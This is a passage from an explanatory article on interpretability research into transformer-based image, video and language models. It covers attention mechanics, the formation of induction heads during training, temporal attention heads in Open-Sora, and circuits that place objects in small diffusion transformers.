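# How large neural networks match information and generate images and video: what interpretability research has found inside them

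## How image and video generators are built, and what a circuit is

An image or video generator is a neural network that produces new pictures or frames from a written prompt and sometimes a reference picture. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of such a network do, for example which parts represent the colour of a coat and which connect the word "coat" to the right patch of the picture. Most current generators are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Language models share this design, so research on images often starts from findings about text.

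### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. In an image generator, it is a small square patch of the image, and in a video generator, it is a patch of a frame. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models today use far more.

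In every layer, attention moves information between tokens, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. In the original design, the MLP expands the vector to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. Both attention and the MLP add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers added, so a late layer can directly use the output of a very early one unless a layer in between has cancelled it. In *DifFRACT* (2026), Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov describe the same additive structure in the image generator FLUX.1.

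An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, eight in the original transformer. For each token a head computes three short vectors, using learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can read from, which gives a matching score for each. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, because long vectors would otherwise produce extreme scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head returns the weighted sum of the values. For all tokens at once:

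Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose a head is updating an image patch and can read from three words, "red", "wooden" and "cube". After the division by √d, the patch's query matches the key of "red" with a score of 2 and the other two keys with a score of 0. Softmax raises e to each score, giving 7.39, 1 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 9.39. The weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the patch receives mostly the value vector of "red" and a little of the other two. If the score for "red" were 6, its weight would be above 0.99. Because the weights always add up to 1, a head with no good match still distributes its full weight among the tokens, so a large weight alone does not prove that a token held useful information.

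Elhage and colleagues show that a head's work has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine where the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it moves and in what form. Two heads can attend to the word "cube" with identical weights while one moves information about shape and the other about material.

Attention ignores order, so designers add position information. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), who built FLUX.1, report in *FLUX.1 Kontext* that each of the model's image tokens has coordinates for time, height and width, with time fixed at zero for a still picture. Diffusion transformers usually let every patch read every other, whereas language models like GPT-3 use a mask that stops each token from reading later ones.

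### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model generates by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) that this could yield high-quality images, with a simple training procedure. Take a real image x₀, pick a random step t between 1 and 1,000, and mix in random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so early steps leave the picture almost intact and the last ones leave almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise ε. The training error is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats these steps until step zero.

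Flow models are closely related to diffusion models, but they follow a straight path between image and noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the version used for Stable Diffusion 3. It mixes the image x₀ with noise ε as z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, with t running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity ε − x₀. Suppose one number in the image has a true value of 3 and its noise is −1. At t = 0.75 the mixture is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, and the velocity is −4. Moving t back by 0.25 brings the number to 1, and moving it back by the full 0.75 recovers the true value of 3 in one step.

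One step is rarely enough in practice. During generation there is no true picture from which to compute the velocity, and with a squared error the best prediction is an average over all the pictures that could have produced the noisy input. When the input is nearly pure noise, that average covers a great many pictures and looks like none of them. The sampler therefore takes a small step and runs the network again on a slightly cleaner input. Batifol and colleagues report that this usually takes 50 to 250 runs of the network per image. Further training, called distillation, reduces the number, and Mazur and colleagues ran a distilled FLUX.1 in four steps. The network uses the same weights at every step and takes t as an extra input. A head may do one job in early steps and another in late ones, so researchers need to report the denoising step as well as the layer for any finding about a diffusion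 model.

Most large generators do all this on compressed images instead of pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid, called the latent, and restores it. They then trained the diffusion model only on latents. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large image and video generators work this way, and early Stable Diffusion used latents with four channels at one eighth of the image's original height and width. This format reduces a 512 × 512 picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) surveys the generators that instead cut the raw image into patches and denoise those.

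In a latent transformer, each image token is a patch of the latent. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, FLUX.1 uses 1,024 image tokens, each covering 16 × 16 pixels, and 512 text tokens.

### Where the prompt meets the picture

A text encoder, usually trained beforehand and then frozen, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. Generators use these vectors in different ways, and the differences matter to anyone experimenting on the generators.

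The early Stable Diffusion models use a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image grid in stages and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Rombach and colleagues gave it access to text through cross-attention layers, in which the queries come from image positions and the keys and values come from the text vectors. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that these layers sit at several resolutions. The layers use the text vectors to update the image positions but don't change the text vectors themselves.

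A diffusion transformer (DiT) replaces the U-Net with a stack of transformer layers. Some DiTs keep cross-attention. In PixArt-α, which *DiT-Air* (2025) compares with later designs, image tokens first attend to each other and then, in a separate layer, to fixed text embeddings. Esser and colleagues argued that a fixed text representation is not ideal, and built the MM-DiT, which joins text and image tokens in one sequence. The two kinds of token have separate weights, but attention covers the whole sequence, so image tokens attend to text tokens and text tokens attend to image tokens. *DiTailed* (2026) describes this design as part of a wider move from U-Nets to transformers, along with straight-line flows and large pretrained text encoders.

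| Design | Example | How image tokens read the prompt | Do text vectors change inside the generator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with cross-attention | Stable Diffusion 1 | Separate layers at several resolutions | No |
| DiT with cross-attention | PixArt-α | A separate layer after attention among image tokens | No |
| MM-DiT, or double-stream | Stable Diffusion 3.5; early blocks of FLUX.1 | Joint attention, separate weights for text and image | Yes |
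| Single-stream | Later blocks of FLUX.1 | Joint attention, shared weights | Yes |

FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream ones. At the end it discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 blocks, all double-stream, and 13 of them contain an extra attention step among image tokens only.

With cross-attention, researchers can study the link between words and image regions by examining specific layers. Joint attention does not confine that link to particular layers. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* that FLUX.2 has no single layer where text and image meet. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also compress the prompt into one summary vector, which, together with the denoising step, rescales activations throughout the network. Esser and colleagues note that this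 vector retains only coarse information, but it means that blocking attention to the text tokens does not completely remove the prompt's influence.

### Generators that predict image tokens in order

Autoregressive image generators work more like language models. They turn pictures into discrete tokens, which are entries in a learned vocabulary of visual codes, and predict those tokens from the ones already produced. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Early models produced one token at a time, row by row, so a 32 × 32 grid took 1,024 predictions. Next-scale models such as Infinity predict all the tokens in a very coarse grid at once, then go on to finer grids that add corrections. The coarse scales set the overall layout, and the fine ones set the detail. The paper's experiments used ten scales for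 a 512 × 512 image.

A diffusion model revises every position at every step, whereas an autoregressive model adds to what it has already produced, so an early mistake remains in the input to everything that follows. Experiments on autoregressive models therefore identify the point they are studying by its scale or its place in the sequence, instead of by the denoising step.

### Attention across video frames

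A video generator also has to keep content consistent from frame to frame. Open-Sora and Latte use two kinds of attention. Spatial attention connects the tokens within one frame, and temporal attention connects tokens at the same location in different frames. Wan, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo use joint attention over all frames at once.

Splitting attention into spatial and temporal steps saves computation. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, studied Open-Sora models with 16 frames of 256 tokens each. At that size, one spatial head working within each frame and one temporal head working across frames at each location together compute about 1.1 million matching scores. A single joint-attention head over all 4,096 tokens would compute about 16.8 million. But the split design cannot directly connect patches that differ in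 both frame and location. When a ball moves from left to right, information about it has to pass through a temporal step and a spatial one, whereas one head in a joint model can directly connect the patch the ball left to the patch where it lands.

Split attention is also easier to study because each temporal head yields a 16 × 16 table for every location, showing which frames attend to which. In a joint model, a researcher must first sum weights over thousands of tokens to get such a table.

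### Features and circuits

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a recognisable property, such as "red" or "cat". The property shows up as a pattern across many numbers in the activation vector, and the vector's dot product with the direction measures how strongly the property is present. Elhage and colleagues give a reason not to expect each property to have its own number. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, so one could rotate the space, adjust the matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream is also short of dimensions, since by their count the neurons in earlier layers outnumber them 100 to 1 at layer 25 of a 50-layer model. Researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

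A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. Two components are connected when one uses the other's output. In a hypothetical example with the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball", a head in the text encoder could copy "red" into the vector for "cube". A cross-attention head in the generator could then match the patches where the cube is forming to the word "cube" and copy that word's value, which would include the colour, into those patches. The two heads would form a circuit for colouring the cube, and neither could colour it alone. The best-known real circuit involves the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

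These parts form during training, and nobody designs them. Engineers choose the number of layers, where text can reach the image, and the training objective. A language model is trained only to give the next token a high probability, and a diffusion model is trained only to predict the noise or velocity accurately. Neither objective has a term for objects, colours or matching words to the right regions. Training adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the error. An attention head that matches colour words to patches can form because the noise in a patch is easier to predict given that the patch should be red.

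The random starting weights affect where such parts end up. When Ha and colleagues trained Open-Sora models from different random seeds, heads with sharply concentrated attention always appeared in the first temporal block, but which heads they were varied from seed to seed.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can find out when a structure appears by examining copies of a network saved at successive points in training. Ha and colleagues tracked every temporal head in nine training runs this way. If a head forms just as the model gains an ability, the head may well be responsible for it, but the timing alone does not prove this.

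Researchers also train small models to test whether an architecture can learn a particular mechanism from a particular kind of data. A researcher who trains a generator only on coloured shapes controls everything in the data and can often examine all the weights. Elhage and colleagues simplified further, studying language models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Researchers have to check separately whether a generator with billions of weights learns the same solution.

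The averaging argument above is theoretical and assumes that a network minimises squared error perfectly, which trained networks do not do. Researchers have to measure how far trained networks fall short.

Inspection means looking at what a component responds to or where it reads from, for example by collecting the pictures that activate a neuron most, or by drawing a head's attention weights over an image. Such pictures are easy to make and easy to overinterpret. Ha and colleagues use attention maps only for description and base causal claims only on interventions.

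Researchers use a probe to test whether a property can be recovered from a network's activations. They record activations for many inputs, label each input (near or far, moving or still), and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information in an accessible form.

Interventions test whether the output depends on a component. In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution and compares the results. Attention knockout removes only selected connections, such as those from image tokens to text tokens. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see which properties of the first run appear in the second. A component can matter even when an intervention shows no effect, because another component may take over its work or the chosen measure may miss the change.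 Ha and colleagues ablated heads that had specialised during training and found no effect on the measure they had fixed in advance, so they don't claim that those heads matter for video quality.

Tracing follows influence from component to component to find the route from an input to an output. In one version, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders, which imitate them using sparse features that are easier to follow, and compute how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one. Mazur and colleagues use their method to explain one feature at one layer, position and denoising step, and test the routes it suggests by intervention.

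Probes and interventions can give different results, because information can be present in the activations without the model using it. For example, the activations for an image patch might contain two numbers, one for redness and one for distance from the camera, and the next layer might multiply the first by 1 and the second by 0. A probe would recover the distance perfectly, but changing that number would not change the picture.

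Ge and colleagues addressed this gap in FLUX.2. They gave the model a reference image in a solid colour and an instruction to draw some object "in this color", without naming the colour. Midway through the network, they copied the text-token activations into a new run with an empty prompt and no reference image. The colour appeared in every case, as judged by a vision-language model, so the text tokens contained the colour. To test whether the generator used it there, they returned to the original task and cut connections from the reference image. Cutting those to the text tokens damaged the output's colour far more than cutting those to the image tokens, which is good evidence that the colour reached the picture through the text tokens.

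## Watching look-up heads form during training

Researchers know more about how induction heads form than about how any other look-up mechanism does. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in two-layer language models, and others have since tracked them through the training of models with billions of weights. Comparable research on video generators studies the heads that connect frames and is much newer.

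### How an induction head copies a word

Suppose a language model has read "the red kite", then some other text, then "the red", and has to predict the next word. For simplicity, assume each word is one token. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict "kite".

Researchers call the earlier one a previous-token head. At each token, it attends to the token just before and copies information about it to the current position. At "kite", it adds to the residual stream the information that the previous token was "red".

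The later one is the induction head. At the second "red", its query encodes the current word. Its keys encode the marks left by the previous-token head, so the query matches the key at "kite", which is marked "preceded by 'red'". The first "red" doesn't match because its mark is "preceded by 'the'". The induction head therefore puts most of its weight on "kite" and copies that word's identity to the current position, which makes "kite" more likely to be predicted next. The circuit normally needs two layers because the previous-token head has to leave the mark before the induction head can use it.

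Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour. They show the model a sequence of random tokens twice. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on knowing which words tend to go together. Averaging the attention on the correct token gives a prefix-matching score between 0 and 1. A behavioural definition is useful because different circuits can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, for example, they saw evidence that another head copies the position of the current token's earlier occurrence, and the induction head then attends one place further on.

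### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 language models at successive points in training to measure how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, which they call in-context learning. They subtracted the average error on the 500th token from the average error on the 50th, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

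In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. During the same period, induction heads formed and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads and had neither the rise nor the bump.

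In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model predicted the end of "Dursleys" much better after the transition, because the name had already appeared. It predicted "Potter" worse in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. An induction head would cause both changes.

Olsson and colleagues used six lines of evidence to argue that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, and rated each one by type of model:

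| Line of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing when heads can form shifts in-context learning | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No experiment |
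| Some heads also do abstract matching | None | None | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help prediction | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones in training | None | None | Analogy |

To shift the timing, they altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key of token j = s · (key of j) + (1 − s) · (key of j − 1)

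Each head learns its own value of s, a number between 0 and 1. The key of "kite" then already contains part of the key of "red", so one layer is enough to form an induction head. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains why such experiments are useful in addition to ablation. Ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model needs the head, but not that the ability arose because the head formed.

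The causal evidence is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. In a model without MLPs, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from heads, so removing a head shows how much it contributes. Removing induction heads from these models eliminated almost all in-context learning. An MLP can combine the output of several heads, which makes the effect of removing one harder to interpret. For the large models, they also had as few as 15 points in time, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. As another possible explanation, they suggest that a model may learn at the transition to use one layer's output in another layer, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once.

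### Copying and other kinds of in-context learning

The broad version of the hypothesis includes abilities beyond copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that met their definition on random tokens and also attended to the matching word in another language during translation. But the finding does not show that such abilities depend on the sudden change.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the incentive to copy by training a 1-billion-parameter model with a loss that ignored every token an induction head could have predicted. In "the red kite … the red kite", the second "red" and the second "kite" would not count. This rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model.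 A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the drop was due to which tokens the loss ignored.

Both models were then tested on 34 tasks that cannot be solved by copying, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples. The model with little incentive to copy averaged 19.5%, and the normal model averaged 20.6%. When the examples never contained the correct answer, the model with little incentive to copy scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Both learned the tasks at about the same time, but the model with little incentive to copy did so without a sudden change in its loss.

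This considerably weakens the claim that the transition drives in-context learning in general. The measure based on the 50th and 500th tokens also mostly reflects copying, since even the normal model showed no sudden improvement on tokens that copying cannot predict. However, the main results come from one random seed per condition, and the altered training still produced some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones.

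The two kinds of ability can separate partly because some heads copy units larger than a token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or concepts, even when these span several tokens, and that work alongside the token-level heads. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

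### Why the head appears suddenly

Researchers can intervene in a small network during training instead of afterwards. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a look-up task with pictures. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the model had to give. Labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them didn't help. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while, the level expected from guessing between the two labels present, then rose abruptly to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

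The researchers repeated the training with only one of the eight second-layer heads switched on. Each head could learn the task by itself, so the extra heads weren't necessary, but they made learning faster. In the finished network, the strongest head reached about 98% accuracy alone. The network also reached about 98% without it because the weaker heads together made up for the loss, so ablating only that head would understate its importance.

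To find out why the change was sudden, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which holds parts of the computation in their finished state from the start of training while the network learns the rest. These experiments led them to divide the circuit into three parts: marking each token with the one before it, matching the query to that mark, and copying the label to the output. The loss fell smoothly from the start when only copying remained to be learned, and the curve was also much smoother than usual when only matching remained. The plateau and sudden drop came from learning the parts together.

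A simple calculation shows why the three parts can grow slowly at first and then accelerate together. Let a, b and c be their strengths, let the output be a × b × c, and let the target be 1. With half the squared error as the loss, training increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) × bc. If all three start at 0.1, that is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as much. Strengthening one part barely reduces the loss while the other two are weak, but as all three grow, each speeds up the growth of the others.

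The division between matching and copying also explained delays in learning. Matching, but not copying, took longer to learn when the data had more kinds of character, and copying took longer when there were more labels.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a similar task mathematically. Their transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. It receives N item-label pairs and an item whose label it must return. With vectors of length D, the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of those weights, whatever the value of D, so 19 numbers can describe all of the possible learning.

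The proof uses symmetry. It assumes that any rotation of the item vectors, the labels or the position vectors leaves the data's statistics unchanged. Rotating the data therefore cannot change the average gradient, and only a few simple weight patterns meet that requirement. If the weights start at zero, every update preserves those patterns.

In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and they correspond to the parts of an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the correct label, and one passes that label to the output. When the researchers trained only these three, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly faster.

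They could then prove the order of formation, which is the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit works:

1. Copying to the output forms first. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, and the correct label is a small part of that average, so outputting it helps slightly. The time this takes grows in proportion to N.
2. Matching forms next. Even before the first layer has learned anything, each label picks up a faint trace of its item. The second layer can begin to use that trace, but the signal is so weak that the time grows with N².
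3. The previous-token step forms last, once the other two make it valuable.

The total time grows with N², so for long contexts, doubling the number of pairs makes training take about four times as long. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the weights start at exactly zero, the gradients are averaged over all possible data, and the input vectors are at right angles to each other. It also assumes that only the three numbers can change, which the experiments support but the theory does not prove.

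If the parts grow gradually, a sudden change should not require special data when it happens. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) supports this for language models. It identified the training samples that contributed most to induction heads and found that these samples were spread evenly over training, even though the induction score rose suddenly. The heads still developed when the researchers removed 95% of the samples in the 100-step window of that rise.

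### Predicting when heads form in ordinary text

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the timing in models trained on natural text. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences per weight update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens per sequence. The number of updates before induction heads appeared followed a simple formula:

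U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Larger batches need fewer updates but more text, so 32 sequences give about 2,200 updates and 71 million tokens. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. This suggests that the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues observed depended on their training settings and is not a fixed property of language models.

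According to this formula, a longer context lets the heads form in fewer updates, whereas in the proof by Muşat and colleagues it slows their formation. The tasks differ. In the proof, each sequence has one question, and extra pairs only add wrong answers to choose from. In ordinary text, a longer context also gives the model more predictions to learn from in each update and more repeated word pairs. Aoyama and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the harder search in their experiments.

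Repeated pairs of tokens were essential for induction heads to form. The experiments used generated text and varied two quantities. Frequency is how often a token reappears after an earlier pair, as when "red" returns after "red kite". Reliability is how often the same continuation then follows. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were such returns and 90% of the returns repeated the earlier continuation. They did not form when the percentages were swapped, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. A model gains little from copying if the copied word is usually wrong. In fully artificial data, repetition alone was not enough. Heads formed, as measured by the prefix-matching score, only if each token also carried some information about the next.

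Heads that join a look-up circuit early in training may not stay in it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three language models with about 1 billion active parameters. Two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit were already detectable within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But only about a third of all the heads in either the early or final circuit were in both, because many early heads later dropped out. For example, if an early circuit has 20 heads, the final one has 12, and they share 8, then the early circuit contains two-thirds of the final heads, but the shared heads are only a third of the 24 heads in either circuit. Some of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of its content.

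### Temporal heads in a video generator

Ha and colleagues studied attention in video generators during training, whereas earlier analyses, including those of how heads handle motion, examined finished or nearly finished models. They trained Open-Sora nine times on short clips of human actions, cut to 16 frames, using three random seeds at each of three sizes (306 million, 760 million and 1.03 billion parameters).

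They gave every temporal head a concentration score at each checkpoint. For one frame, let p₁ to p₁₆ be the weights that the head gives to the 16 frames. The score is:

concentration = 1 − H(p) / log 16, where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H(p) is the entropy, which measures how widely the attention is spread. If a head spreads its attention evenly over two frames, H(p) = log 2. Since log 16 is four times log 2, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. An even spread over four frames gives 0.5, an even spread over all 16 gives 0, and attention to a single frame gives 1. The researchers averaged the score over all frames and image locations.

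In one of the 760-million-parameter runs, the mean score over all 448 heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110, while the mean for 16 selected heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488. The overall mean did not reflect this rise because the mean for the other 432 heads fell to 0.096.

The selection rule required a statistically detectable change in trend and an increase of more than 0.1, so the selected heads were bound to show an increase. It is more informative that every run had such heads while the overall mean stayed flat or fell. They made up 3.6% to 12.8% of heads in the four main runs. That share is unstable, since two runs of the largest model that differed only in their random seed had 75 and 26 selected heads. The researchers wrote the rule after seeing the 760-million-parameter runs but fixed it before analysing the largest model, so the largest model's results are a fairer test.

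Two of the 760-million-parameter runs had five selected heads in the same positions, where chance would give fewer than one. All five were in the first temporal block, the one that contained selected heads in every run. Within that block, however, the positions matched no more often than chance would predict. At one position, the head attended mostly to the next frame in one run and mostly to the previous frame in the other.

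The attention patterns recurred more reliably than the positions. The researchers analysed the attention maps of 34 selected heads, of which 20 ended up attending mostly to the same frame, 13 to a neighbouring frame, and one remained diffuse. A head that attends to the previous frame is similar to the previous-token head in text in where it attends, but the maps do not show whether a later head uses the information for a look-up.

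The ablation did not show what these heads do. The researchers removed ten selected heads, generated 32 videos, and compared them with videos made by the intact model and by a model missing ten other heads. They measured quality by warp error, the mismatch between one frame, shifted along the estimated motion, and the next. It was 0.0285 for the intact model, 0.0257 without the selected heads and 0.0254 without the others, so removing heads seemed to improve the videos slightly. But both ablations also reduced movement, and warp error falls almost automatically when less moves, whether or not objects remain consistent. The experiment therefore neither establishes nor rules out an effect on quality.

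### Comparing the onsets in text and video

Induction heads in a language model tend to form within one narrow window of training. In each of the main 760-million-parameter video runs, the selected heads began to concentrate their attention at widely different times, from about step 2,000 to beyond step 60,000. Individual heads could still change quickly. One head's attention to its own frame rose from 18% at step 13,000 to 52% at step 26,000, while another head's attention sharpened gradually over the whole run.

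The prefix-matching and concentration scores measure different things, so this contrast does not show that text models learn suddenly and video models gradually. To score high on prefix matching, a head must attend to the token that followed the earlier match. The concentration score does not depend on whether a head attends to the right frame, so a head that always attends to frame 1 and a head that finds the frame where a ball was last visible could both score close to 1.

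The concentration score can also rise without any change in which frames a head weights most heavily. In the earlier example of a patch reading three words, "red" received 79% of the weight. If training doubled all the matching scores, that share would rise to 96%, but the words would still rank in the same order. Ha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The selected video heads probably do several different jobs, whereas a count of induction heads covers only one behaviour. Other attention patterns in text models form at different times from induction heads. In the two models Xu studied that were trained on the same corpus, attention sinks became widespread only after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as induction heads needed. The sinks spread gradually in one model and abruptly in the other. If researchers scored text heads only by how concentrated their attention is, they would mix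 sinks with induction heads and could easily find that text heads also form at scattered times.

In text models, prediction measurably improves around the time look-up heads form, and experiments in small models link the improvement to those heads. But in video, Ha and colleagues found no reliable relationship between concentration and video quality across eight checkpoints. A closer counterpart to the text experiments would use clips of random content that repeat halfway through and measure how much attention each head gives to the frame that followed the earlier match.

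## Small image generators trained from scratch on controlled tasks

Ha and colleagues could see which frames a temporal head attended to but could not tell what the head was for, partly because real clips vary in many ways at once. Small generators trained on simple drawings avoid that difficulty. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) used such generators in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* to study how a model puts two objects in the arrangement a prompt describes.

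Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) note in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* that large text-to-image models score above 80% on benchmark prompts with one object but often below 50% on prompts with several.

### Two shapes on a grey background

Wang and colleagues' training set has 10,000 pictures, each 128 × 128 pixels. Each picture shows two different shapes (from circle, triangle and square), one red and one blue. The caption gives their arrangement as one of eight relations: left, right, above, below and the four diagonals. A typical caption is "red square is below and to the right of blue circle". Each relation has several wordings, and each colour word is left out half the time.

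The generators follow the PixArt design, so text reaches the image only through cross-attention. Each picture becomes an 8 × 8 grid of image tokens. The models range in size from three layers with three heads each to twelve layers with twelve heads each.

The main comparison is between two text encoders. One is T5-XXL, a large pretrained language model whose attention mixes information from different words, so its vector for "circle" depends on the rest of the sentence. The other gives each word a fixed random vector and adds a pattern that marks the word's position. These vectors contain no information about meaning or neighbouring words, so the generator has to do all the combining of words itself.

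A third version omits the position pattern, so the model has no information about word order. "Red square above blue circle" then has the same words as the descriptions of three other scenes, in which the colours, the places or both are swapped. A model choosing among the four at random would match colours to shapes half the time and get the whole scene right a quarter of the time. The largest model of this kind drew the correct shapes in 86% of images, so random choice would match the colours correctly in about 43% of images and get the whole scene right in about 21%, close to the measured rates of 41.5% and 20.7%.

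With position patterns, the largest random-vector model placed the objects correctly in 84% of images, and the largest T5 model did so in 81%. Wang and colleagues call this accuracy near-perfect, which overstates it, but the two models' scores are close enough for a comparison.

### Colour comes first and arrangement last

Both models learned to produce the right colours first, then the right shapes, then the right colour on each shape, and finally the right arrangement. The T5 model learned faster, with shorter gaps between the stages. It matched colours to shapes almost as soon as it could draw the shapes, whereas the random-vector model learned this gradually.

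Part of this order follows from the scoring. The evaluation program checks the arrangement only after it has found exactly one object that fits each description, so the arrangement score cannot exceed the binding score. The scoring does not explain why colour came before shape, or why the random-vector model took so long to progress from binding to arrangement.

### How "below and to the right" places the square

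To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues grouped image tokens by object and words by type, then averaged each head's attention between the groups. In the largest random-vector model, one head in an early layer stood out for its attention from the first-named object to the relation words. They call it the spatial relation head. A head two layers later, which they call the object generation head, linked each object to its own shape word.

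At the first of the 14 denoising steps for the prompt "red square is below and to the right of the blue ...", the canvas is pure noise, but every image token already contains a code for its position. The relation head turns that code into a query and the relation words into keys. The match between them strengthens smoothly from the top left of the canvas to the bottom right. This gradient is the sum of one for "below" and one for "right".

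The researchers also found such heads directly from the weights, without generating any pictures. They compared each head's matching scores with an ideal gradient:

T(x, y) = dₓ · x + d_y · y

Here x runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, y runs from −1 at the top to 1 at the bottom, and (dₓ, d_y) is the direction of the relation. For "below and to the right", both components are 1/√2, so the ideal score is about 1.41 in the bottom-right corner, 0 in the centre and −1.41 in the top-left corner. A head whose scores vary across the image like the ideal scores for all eight relations is a candidate relation head.

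The relation head then writes a tag into the image tokens marking where the first-named object should go. The object head is most active later, around steps 4 to 8. In this head, tagged tokens attend to "square", and the tokens where the other object is forming attend to "circle". The head then copies information about each shape into its place. By steps 4 to 6, the model's estimate of the finished picture shows both objects in their final positions.

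Three tests support this account. In the first, the researchers removed the relation head's contribution from the relation words, and arrangement accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. Removing other heads had almost no effect. (The intact model scored lower here than in the broader evaluation.) Without the relation head, the model did little better than chance, which is about 30% averaged over the eight relations. Chance is this high because the scoring is lenient. It accepts any clearly higher position as "above", so randomly placed objects would be right about 40% of the time for "above" and a little under 20% for "upper right".

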